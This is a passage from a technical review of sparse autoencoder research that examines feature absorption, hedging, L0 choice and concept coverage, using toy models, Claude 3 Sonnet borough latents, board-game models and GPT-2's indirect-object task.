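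The proof covers one family of weights, so it doesn't establish that full absorption gives the lowest loss of all possible dictionaries. It does show that the clean dictionary isn't optimal, because absorption gives a lower loss even when every true feature is linear and sparse and has a latent available to it. More training data of the same kind would not change this.

### Weak firing and looser hierarchies

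An absorbing latent adds $p$ and $c$ in a fixed ratio, so it reconstructs them less accurately if their strengths vary independently. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary slightly, the parent latent again fired alongside the child, as a small correction. Its value was 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and 0.22 when parent and child were both present at full strength. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75 with the child present, the latent did not fire. They call this pattern partial absorption. A researcher who dismisses weak firings as noise would miss most of these cases too.

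The hierarchy doesn't have to be strict either. In another run, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00.

Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty, because a latent saved on one feature can be used to reconstruct another. This toy model had 12 true features and allowed two active latents per input on average. The stated frequencies add up to about 2.14 true features per input, so the limit was slightly too low. If every input had latents to spare, absorption would have no benefit in this design, which suggests that the choice of L0 matters a good deal.

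### Hedging when there are too few latents

Absorption occurs when the parent and child features both have latents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied what happens when one of two related features has no latent.

Their simplest autoencoder had a single latent for two true features at right angles. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more frequent one correctly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, and in a fifth of the first's appearances, the latent also aligned with the second, about a quarter as strongly as with the first. The researchers call this feature hedging, because the latent partly covers two features instead of representing one exactly.

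The reconstruction error causes this. In one of their examples, the parent occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with the child in 10%, and the encoder and decoder share a single direction of length 1. If that direction is exactly $p$, the reconstruction omits the child and the average squared error is 0.10. Minimizing the error gives a direction proportional to about $p + 0.30c$, which reduces the average to about 0.07. The mixed latent adds a small error when the parent occurs alone, but it reduces the error by more when both occur.

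Increasing the sparsity penalty doesn't help in this hierarchical case, because mixing in the child never makes the latent fire on more inputs. It can help when two features are merely correlated, because mixing them causes extra firings. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other, and a stronger penalty again makes no difference.

Hedging is one way merging happens. It alters the encoder and decoder in roughly the same way, whereas absorption damages the parent's encoder but leaves its decoder correct. A wider dictionary reduces hedging because it has room for the missing features, but it tends to have more absorption.

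To look for hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents each to trained autoencoders and continued training. They compared each extended autoencoder with a copy trained on the same text without the additions. If the old latents had been carrying pieces of missing features, their decoder columns should lose those pieces once the new latents are added. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the old columns shifted more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. The effect was much larger in narrow autoencoders but still present at the greatest width, 65,536 latents.

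In one example of this mixing, a latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most in the opposite direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. This looks like a parent losing a piece of its child, as the theory predicts. However, attributing all of the shift to hedging relies on a toy-model finding that absorption leaves the parent's decoder unchanged.

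### Mixing when L0 is wrong

A dictionary can have a latent for every true feature and still mix the features if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created data with five true features, of which two were present on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another autoencoder from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first. When they reversed the correlation, these components became negative.

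Negative components of other concepts could be widespread in a real dictionary's latents because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter.

In a larger model with 50 true features, about 11 were present per input. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were correct. The researchers then built a dictionary from the true directions and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its reconstruction error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary with the wrong latents. They also proved that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

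Researchers usually compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower error at a given L0. In this experiment, that rule would lead them to choose a mixed dictionary over the correct one.

Training that began with a high L0 and lowered it to 11 found the right features, but training that began with too low an L0 and raised it stayed partly stuck with wrong ones. To find the right L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder columns, which is higher when latents share pieces of the same features. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 that their method picked coincided with the best sparse probing results. They conclude that most commonly used dictionaries have too low an L0.

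That conclusion deserves some weight, but finding a single correct L0 is partly a result of using synthetic data, where the average number of true features is known and the same process generates every input. In the first-letter test, the best L0 differed from letter to letter, so a value that suits the dictionary on average may still be wrong for a particular concept.

### When the general direction replaces its children

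A different question is when the specific concepts disappear and only the general one remains. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a boundary for this. In their model, each child is a shared parent direction $v$ plus its own direction of strength $\alpha$, so "apple" might be "fruit" plus whatever distinguishes apples. All the directions are at right angles. If $k$ children are present at once, the activation is

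$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the direction peculiar to child $i$. One dictionary has a latent for each child and reconstructs $x$ exactly with $k$ active latents, at a cost of $\lambda k$. The other has only the parent. It pays $\lambda$ for one active latent but loses everything that distinguishes the children, an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

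$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With three children and $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is at $\lambda = 0.25 \times 3/2 = 0.375$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 1.5 with the child latents and $0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25$ with the parent, so dropping the children lowers the loss. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the losses are 0.6 and 0.95, so the children are kept.

The paper calls this outcome parent absorption, which is confusing because it is nearly the reverse of the "short" case, where the dictionary had a latent for the specific word and the general latent did not fire on that word. In this outcome, the general direction survives but no latent distinguishes the children, which this report would call merging or absence. *HiPACE* says that its notion of absorption differs from the one behind the first-letter metric.

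The formula also depends on several siblings being present together. With $k = 1$, a parent latent can never win, because it doesn't reduce the number of active latents and still leaves an error. A single token rarely names two weekdays and has only one first letter, so the boundary has little bearing on the tests in the previous section. It applies better to passages about several related things.

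Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found the switch within 15% of the formula's prediction in all 30 synthetic settings they checked. This mostly checks the algebra, because the test directly compared the losses of the same two dictionaries that the formula compares. When they trained autoencoders, the switch came within one step of L0 of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the families had 16 children, and the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own directions, a mixture the formula doesn't account for.

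They also report that decoder directions in a small language model, Pythia-160m, follow the ordering that the theory predicts for families of nouns, including families they had held back. They had dropped their preregistered measure after finding that family size dominated it, but they settled on the replacement before scoring the held-back families. Their argument that hedging can't explain the result is weak. They cite the close agreement between encoder and decoder directions (median cosine 0.94), but hedging alters both in roughly the same way, so this doesn't rule it out.

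### Recovering 3,200 known directions

The toy models above are tiny, and each was designed to isolate one failure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how many true features an autoencoder recovers when there are far more features than dimensions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each input from about 20 of them. They also matched the autoencoders to the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, an advantage nobody has with a real model.

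In one version, all the true features were equally frequent. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs to about three in a million, imitating the long tail of rare concepts in text. The table shows the share of true features that each design recovered. Matryoshka, the fourth design, trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

| Design | Equal frequencies | Long-tailed frequencies |
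|---|---:|---:|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | almost none | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 true features. The three failing designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. With long-tailed frequencies, explained variance was about 71%, which researchers might well accept as a sign of a decent dictionary.

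Part of the explanation is that almost all the features the autoencoders recovered were among the most frequent. Under the stated distribution, the most frequent 8% of features supply about 55% of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43% supply nearly 99%, so missing the remaining 57% barely raises the loss. The result with equal frequencies is harder to dismiss, because there the dictionaries reconstructed two-thirds of the variance with almost no correct directions. With 3,200 latents to choose from in 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 will come reasonably close to most inputs. The same paper also reports that, on real activations, dictionaries with partly random components scored nearly as well as trained ones.

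TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its hard limit on every input leaves training less room for alternative solutions. This interpretation is plausible, but a limit of exactly 20 doesn't match data in which the number of features varies around 20. The results still show that different training methods can lead to near-perfect recovery or near-total failure on identical data.

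#### What a recovery score measures

These percentages come from comparing decoder columns with true directions, which can mislead, as the absorption example shows. The parent latent's decoder column has a cosine of 1 with $p$, so the parent counts as recovered even though its latent doesn't fire when the child concept is present. The child latent fires exactly when it should, but its column points along $p + c$ and has a cosine of 0.71 with $c$, so a cut-off of 0.8 would count the child as missed.

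Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, gives more direct evidence that a latent may match a feature's direction well and still be useless. In his toy model, 22 true features each matched a decoder column with a cosine of at least 0.90. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the matching latents never fired when their feature was present, compared with 2 in a well-trained one. Some of these failures occur because two features point in opposite directions and a latent can respond to only one of them. Bal's score ignores the sign of the cosine, so it counts both features as recovered. The score that Korznikov and colleagues use keeps the sign and avoids this mistake, but it still doesn't check whether a latent fires.

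#### How far synthetic data carry over

Synthetic data can refute general claims. If an autoencoder fails on activations that are exact sums of sparse, linear features, then sparsity and linearity don't guarantee recovery. Synthetic data can't show how often the same failure occurs in a language model, because real activations may not be sums of single directions.

The synthetic task can also be harder than the real one. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap with a cosine of about 0.1, so when 19 other features are present, their combined interference on one feature is around 0.44, or nearly half its usual strength. The synthetic data has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while a dictionary with an L0 of 59 on Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations uses only about 2.6 active latents per 100 dimensions. The 7–9% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share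 of concepts a Gemma dictionary recovers.

### Conditions under which recovery is possible

The negative results leave open whether sparse dictionaries can recover true features under any reasonable conditions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that they can, under assumptions that help to explain the failures. (They used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems and published machine-checked proofs.)

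They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from a list of $M$, and that the feature directions are distinct enough for the activation to determine which features are present. They also assume that every combination of $K$ features occurs with strengths that vary enough. Under these conditions, the true dictionary is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active latents per input, and a dictionary with fewer latents in total must use at least twice as many at once on some input.

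The features "starts with S" and "short" violate the assumption about combinations, because the word "short" always starts with S. A unique solution is therefore no longer guaranteed, and the absorbed dictionary, which reconstructs everything equally well, is also possible.

A further theorem covers dictionaries that are too small. If no feature always accompanies another, each input has exactly $K$ features, and the dictionary uses the right $K$, then a dictionary of $m$ latents recovers the most frequent features first. A feature with frequency $p_i$ is certain to be among them if

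$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where the sum covers all features less frequent than the $m$-th and $C$ is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. Going from 10,000 latents to a million would then increase the guaranteed number only tenfold. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg describe this guarantee as fairly weak and found much better recovery in simulations.

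Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries were large enough for every feature and still missed most of them, but this does not refute the theorem. The theorem describes what a dictionary would contain if its loss were within a constant factor of the best possible, and it does not guarantee that training will find such a dictionary. The dictionaries that left about 30% of the variance unexplained were probably far from that threshold. The theorem also allows any rule for choosing the active latents, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to choose them with one linear step followed by a cut-off, where interference can easily cause errors.

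For hierarchies, the theory predicts that a large enough dictionary recovers parents and children together. This seems to conflict with absorption, but the assumptions differ. The theorem fixes the number of active latents at the right value, so a dictionary gains nothing by using one fewer. It also allows the child to be stronger than the parent on some inputs. Absorption subtracts the child's strength from the parent latent's value, so on those inputs the parent latent would have to be negative, which isn't allowed. In the four-feature toy model, both strengths were always 1 and the penalty favored any reduction in latent activity.

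Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested the prediction on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In Google's gemini-embedding-2, the best latent for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of the "ab" examples when the dictionary had 512 latents. With 2,048 latents, the best one fired on only 24%, and separate latents covered prefixes such as "ab" and "ap" instead. With 131,072 latents, the figure was back to 95%. That dictionary also had latents for the longer prefixes, but they fired on only about 75% to 87% of their examples.

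The largest dictionary could use 128 latents per text and the two smaller ones only 32, so the dictionaries differed in more than width. When the researchers allowed 128 at every width, the dip disappeared, so they suspect that an overly strict limit on active latents was the main cause. This fits the toy models, in which absorption is advantageous only if active latents are limited or penalized. It is less clear whether allowing more active latents would also help the residual-stream dictionaries in the first-letter test, a question Peng, Kleinberg and Garg leave to future work.

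## Dictionaries checked against lists of known concepts

The first-letter test measured how often a letter's latent failed to fire, and every letter had at least one latent that stood out. For other concepts, the dictionary may have no latent at all. Researchers can measure a dictionary's coverage of a complete list of concepts, such as the boroughs of a city or the squares of a game board, by counting how many of them have a latent.

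### London boroughs

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, includes an early count of this kind. The brain-science and tourist-attraction latents discussed above come from the same study. The researchers trained three ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

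To look for a concept, they followed three steps:

1. Give the model a phrase that ends with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record which latents are active on the last token.
2. Take the five most strongly active latents and have Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each one fires on.
3. Have a human rater read the explanations and decide whether any of them specifically names the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

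Some of the rater's decisions were close. The rater rejected an explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman, but narrowly accepted one that mentioned such physicists, "especially" Feynman.

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and can name dozens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found latents in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, leaving about 13 for which they found none.

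The search could have missed some borough latents. One that ranked sixth on the last token would not have reached the rater, and neither would one whose machine-written explanation was too general, such as "places in London". The search was also lenient, because one prompt was enough for a latent to count. A latent that fires on half the mentions of Hackney would count as much as one that fires on all of them. The brain-science latent would probably pass, although it did not fire on most of the relevant snippets in Anthropic's later test. The 60% is therefore an estimate of how many boroughs have a latent, and doesn't measure how reliably those latents fire.

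### How common a concept has to be

The researchers then looked at what determines whether a concept has a latent. Chemical elements that are common in text almost always had one, while elements that are rare or absent did not. To measure this, they surveyed elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can express and that vary widely in frequency. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name, with a space on either side, in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. (This overcounts a few, such as the element lead.)

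The larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the pattern was similar in all four categories. In each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}},$$

where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live latents. A latent counts as dead if it doesn't fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens. This matters because 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead. The table gives the arithmetic for all three.

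| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live | $1/N_{\text{live}}$, in mentions per billion tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about 970 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 370 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | about 85 |

In the largest dictionary, a concept with 85 mentions per billion tokens has slightly better than even odds of having its own latent. A concept with one mention per billion tokens is far below the threshold, and Templeton and colleagues would expect to need on the order of a billion live latents to find it.

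Training such a dictionary would take a very large amount of compute. If an autoencoder has to see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, as they suggest, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute grows with the product of the two, so going from 12 million live latents to a billion would multiply the latents and the data by about 85 each, and the compute by about 7,000, assuming the share of dead latents stays the same.

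The rule is probabilistic, so some concepts above the threshold have no latent and some below it do. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided, and each rose gradually over a range of frequencies. This agrees with the synthetic experiments in the previous section, where dictionaries recovered mostly the most frequent true features. But the survey can't show whether frequency in the autoencoders' training text or in the model's own training text matters, because the two texts were very similar. An autoencoder may miss a rare element because its training text had too few examples, or because the model represents that element only faintly.

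Training on text chosen to contain more examples would help if the first explanation is right, but much less if the second is. The model can name all the boroughs, which suggests that weak knowledge isn't the whole explanation. However, naming them doesn't prove that the model has a separate direction for each one.

Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary without a latent for New York City could have one for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state", which together would identify the city. A concept without its own latent can therefore still be present in the reconstruction, but someone searching the dictionary for it would not find it unless they already knew which latents to combine.

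Adding latents fills some gaps. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart among the corresponding latents of the smallest. But some of the extra latents split concepts that the smallest dictionary already covered. Its one latent for San Francisco became eleven narrower ones in the largest.

### The squares of a game board

Researchers have to assume that the model represents each borough or element separately. Board games allow a stricter test, because a model trained only on lists of moves has to keep track of the pieces to predict legal moves well, and researchers can calculate the true position after every move.

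The standard example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on games of Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. Linear probes on its activations can recover the board state almost perfectly, provided the labels are "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white". Researchers first chose the wrong labels for this model, and any test against a list of human concepts may make the same mistake.

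An early attempt to find these concepts in a dictionary, in 2024, recovered few of them. The list had 192 entries, each stating that a particular square was empty, held the player's own piece or held the opponent's. Linear probes identified 180 of them with an AUROC above 0.9. A dictionary of 1,024 latents at layer 6 had latents that met the same cut-off for only 9, all of them for empty squares. The best latent for an occupied square reached 0.86. Using an earlier layer and separate encoder and decoder weights raised the count to 33. The underlying model was also weaker than the original OthelloGPT, with an error rate of about 5% in predicting legal moves, compared with 0.01%.

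Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They used the original OthelloGPT, trained on 20 million random games, and a chess model of the same size, trained on 16 million human games. The chess model makes legal moves 99.8% of the time. For each model, they trained more than 500 autoencoders on layer 6, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents and several training methods. Their chess list had 768 entries, one for each of twelve kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. The Othello list had 128, because they left out empty squares.

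#### Two ways of counting

They scored the dictionaries in two ways. What they call coverage is an average:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(\text{latent } i \text{ above } t,\ g)$$

Here $G$ is the list of concepts, and $t$ is a cut-off set at some fraction of the latent's highest value. The score is the F1 of the best latent at the best cut-off for each concept, averaged over the list. This differs from dictionary coverage as this report uses the term, because it doesn't count how many concepts the dictionary found. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the concepts have perfect latents and the rest have none, or that every concept has a mediocre one. "Mean best F1" is a clearer name for this score.

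The other score, board reconstruction, combines latents. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every latent that indicates a given piece on a given square with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that the piece was there whenever any of those latents fired, and computed the F1 for the whole board. The table shows the best results. As a baseline, they trained autoencoders on copies of the models with random weights.

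| Game and score | Linear probe | Dictionary, trained model | Dictionary, random weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chess, mean best F1 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, mean best F1 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The dictionaries do about half as well as linear probes on the first score and come fairly close to them on the second. An appendix to the paper gives lower figures for chess pieces, 0.41 and 0.67, so the exact numbers need some caution. The gap between the two scores arises because many latents respond to a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Suppose the knight is on f3 in 100 positions, and each of ten latents fires on a different ten of those positions and nowhere else. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is only 0.18, even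 though the ten latents together identify the knight in all 100 positions.

This result helps show whether the information is in the dictionary, but it is less useful for discovering the concept there. The researchers could combine the ten latents because they had 1,000 games labelled with the position of every piece. Someone who had never heard of knights would see ten latents that each represent a different complicated situation.

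The choice of test positions also affects the scores. Games mostly start with the pieces in the same places, so a latent that tracks the move number can predict many of them without representing the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore excluded pieces on their starting squares. A dictionary trained on the chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction with these pieces included and 0.01 without them.

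Their scores also showed that dictionaries with 8,192 latents found board concepts better than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures of sparsity and model performance on reconstructed activations. Most work on new designs still relied on such indirect measures, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) complained when they introduced *SAEBench*.

#### Check, forks and pins

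Averages over squares hide a lot of variation. The variation is easier to see in Karvonen and colleagues' second chess list, which covers facts that matter for strategy. The table gives F1 scores for a linear probe, the best single latent, and the best single latent for the model with random weights.

| Concept | Linear probe | Best latent | Best latent, random weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
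| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| A given square is a legal destination | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The autoencoders successfully recovered check and en passant, a special pawn capture. The best latents nearly match the probe, and no latent from the model with random weights comes close. The queen result is less convincing, since a latent can do almost as well without a trained model. The list of moves is usually enough to tell whether someone has captured the queen.

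The clearest miss is "can give check". A probe detects it with an F1 of 0.93 in the trained model but only 0.19 in the one with random weights, so the trained model has learned it. The best latent scores 0.54, hardly better than the 0.52 of the best latent for the model with random weights. A latent that fired on every position would also score 0.52 if the player could give check in 35% of them. Combining precise latents gave an F1 of only 0.27. Forks and pins are less informative because the probe does poorly on them, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent them linearly.

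The choice of which concepts to test explains some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it. OthelloGPT has to predict legal moves, so its natural concepts might be "this move is legal" or "these five squares in a row are mine", and a dictionary that represents those instead of single squares may be describing the model correctly. The early Othello dictionary did contain a latent for a run of five white discs. But in the chess model, whose task is to predict moves, the best latents for legal destinations scored 0.63 on average, compared with 0.92 for the probe.

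#### Limits of the board-game evidence

Board games may be unusually hard for sparse autoencoders. A mid-game Othello board has about 30 discs, so a dictionary with one latent per occupied square would need about 30 active latents for the discs alone. According to *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the latents of an Othello model are far denser than those of language models. In some of the Othello model's later layers, L0 came close to 128, the full dimension of its activations. In that case, sparsity is a poor guide to the model's concepts, and a strict limit on active latents would favour latents for whole configurations of discs.

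In another respect, Othello may be too easy. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a follow-up post on the same experiments, reports that OthelloGPT's own neurons did quite well on the mean best F1 without any autoencoder. The dictionaries' score of 0.52 may therefore be partly due to the model itself.

Newer work on such models is more favourable to sparse autoencoders, but it tests somewhat different things. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares them with linear probes on OthelloGPT and argues that the autoencoders capture concepts built from simpler parts more robustly and separate them better. Zhang (2026), in a thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for a readable rule for each latent of a transformer trained in a tightly controlled domain. For more than 70% of the latents, a single decision tree fully explained the latent. This is evidence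 that latents have clear meanings, but a dictionary could score 100% on this test and still have no latent for half the concepts on a list.

### Names in a sentence

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses a task for which other researchers had already worked out much of the language model's computation. GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the indirect object, Mary. The model detects which name occurs twice and where, then copies the other name. Three properties describe each prompt: the indirect object's name, the repeated subject's name, and which of them comes first.

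Before testing any autoencoder, they used the labels to build a reference dictionary. For each value $v$ of a property, such as "the subject is John", they took

$$u_v = \text{mean}(x \mid v) - \text{mean}(x),$$

the average activation on prompts with that value minus the overall average. An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three of these vectors. To change one property, they subtracted its vector and added another. Where they could measure the effect clearly, the model's answer agreed more than 80% of the time with its answer when they substituted the activation from a prompt that really had the new value. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it shows that the model acts on these directions.

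Autoencoders trained on activations from the task itself and those trained on ordinary web text both had many latents that matched the three properties or combinations of them. But two failures stood out, both in the query of an attention head in layer 10. The query is a vector of 64 numbers that determines which earlier words the head reads from.

#### One name hides the other

The model uses both names in that query, since removing either one changes the gap between its scores for the right and wrong name by about 0.5. The dictionaries often had a latent for every possible indirect object, but they never had subject latents for more than 22 of the 216 names. The researchers call this feature occlusion.

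To rule out bad settings, they tried dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, sparsity penalties across two orders of magnitude and up to 6,000 passes through the data. They used 100,000 training prompts, more than the roughly 93,000 possible combinations of names and order, and a match required an F1 of only 0.5. Neither rarity nor a lack of examples or latents can explain this result, so it is a different kind of failure from the missing boroughs.

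The vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects, which was the most obvious difference between the two sets of names. To test whether this mattered, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect object's vector from each activation and trained new autoencoders. As the fraction grew, the dictionaries gained latents for subjects and lost latents for indirect objects.

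A short calculation shows how a small difference in length could have a large effect. Suppose a direction contributes $m$ to an activation and a latent along it takes the value $f$. The loss from that direction is $(m-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = m - \lambda/2$. Compared with having no latent, where the loss is $m^2$, this saves

$$\left(m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, representing a direction of length 1.0 lowers the autoencoder's loss by 0.25, and representing one of length 0.8 lowers it by 0.09. A 20% difference in length thus changes the reduction by almost a factor of three.

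However, this can't be the full explanation, because both savings are large when the penalty is weak, and the subjects were missing at every penalty the researchers tried. Their toy model doesn't fully explain the result either. They added pairs of random vectors with the lengths observed in GPT-2 Small and found that autoencoders had more trouble with the shorter ones when a match required an F1 of 0.9. The difference shrank and eventually disappeared at lower cut-offs, but in GPT-2 Small it was clear even at 0.5.

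#### A yes/no property with ten latents

The dictionaries split the order of the two names into ten or more latents, although the order has only two possible values and two latents would be enough. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts that shared the same name order but no other recognizable property, and these sets barely overlapped. The latents aren't just noise, because different training runs and different training data produced latents that resembled each other more than chance would predict.

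Makelov and colleagues reproduced this over-splitting with synthetic data from two clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The ideal dictionary would have one latent for each cloud. But they constructed a partly random dictionary of 1,000 latents that achieved a lower loss than the best two-latent solution at every sparsity penalty they checked. This holds even with unlimited data, so collecting more examples would not help. Reconstructing the scatter within each cloud also lowers the loss, and two latents can reconstruct little of it.

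#### Later tuning

These results come from older designs with an L1 penalty, and the researchers had not tuned their main autoencoders very thoroughly. In the first versions trained on task data, editing a few latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. In those trained on web text, it was often necessary to edit 32 or more latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, a workshop paper on the same task, describes the original evaluation as mostly exploratory.

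*SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* reports a wider search for good settings, after which autoencoders trained on task data came close to the reference dictionary at editing. TopK autoencoders did better than older designs in most cases. The improvement is substantial, but an edit can succeed by changing several latents at once, so it doesn't show that each subject's name now has its own latent. Training on prompts from one task also isn't possible for a concept nobody knows about.

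### How much depends on the matching rule

Makelov and colleagues describe a dictionary that would make a coverage score almost arbitrary. The 216 names are arranged in a circle, and each pair of neighbours shares one latent, so every name has two latents that together identify it exactly. The dictionary therefore captures all 216 names with 216 latents.

Now look for a latent for "Mary". If all the names are equally common, either of her latents fires on every Mary and on as many cases of a neighbour, so its recall is 1, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.5, the dictionary covers all 216 names, and with a cut-off of 0.7 it covers none. More generally, a latent shared equally by $g$ names has an F1 of

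$$\frac{2}{g+1}$$

for each of them, which is 0.5 for three names and 0.4 for four.

They found that their autoencoders resembled this example, with latents for small and overlapping sets of names, more than any other arrangement they had considered. So when they searched for descriptions of latents, they let each description list up to 10 names, or up to 30 for autoencoders trained on web text. This makes it easier to find some meaning for a latent, but a dictionary whose latents match lists of names has found any one name only in a weaker sense.

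Percentages from different tests can't be compared directly, because each test used a different criterion for a match. The borough count accepted any latent whose written explanation named the borough, the early Othello count required an AUROC above 0.9, and the names test required an F1 above 0.5. Comparisons within a test are safer because the same criterion applies to both sides. Indirect objects and subjects were judged by the same cut-off, as were the probe and the latents for "can give check".

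### Where the missing concepts are

When a concept has no latent, the information about it has to be somewhere, since the probe found it in the activation. Write the activation as the reconstruction plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + e$. For a probe with direction $p$, the signal then splits into two parts:

$$p \cdot x = p \cdot \hat{x} + p \cdot e$$

If most of the signal is in the first part, the dictionary contains the concept in another form. It may be inside a more specific latent, as with "short", or spread over several latents, as with the knight on f3. If most of the signal is in the second part, the dictionary has lost the concept, and no combination of latents will recover it in full.

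Makelov and colleagues ran a version of this comparison for their whole task. In one experiment, they replaced activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and checked how well GPT-2 Small could still choose the right name. In another, they replaced the activations with an average activation plus the reconstruction error, so that the model received only what the dictionary had failed to capture. The reference dictionary did well on both tests. Autoencoders trained on task data did significantly worse, though not disastrously, and those trained on web text did worse still, leaving more of the information about the names in the error.

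It is hard to tell from this experiment how much dictionaries lose in general. Most of the web-text autoencoders had an L0 between 2 and 12, which is very sparse, and on ordinary text they preserved between 40% and 90% of what the activations contributed to the model's predictions. The board-game results are also inconclusive. The best chess reconstruction scored 0.85, compared with 0.98 for the probe, and Karvonen and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the dictionaries lose some of the model's information. But their method reconstructs the board using only latents with a precision of at least 0.95, so less precise latents could still contain some of the missing information.

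The missing boroughs could be in either place. In the Claude dictionaries, the error contained up to 35% of the variance, easily enough to include them. Their absence would barely change the training loss. If a borough appears in one token out of 20 million, losing it completely would raise the unexplained share of the variance by about 0.000005 percentage points, even on the generous assumption that it accounts for all the variance on those tokens.

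## Concepts split across many latents: dictionaries compared with each other

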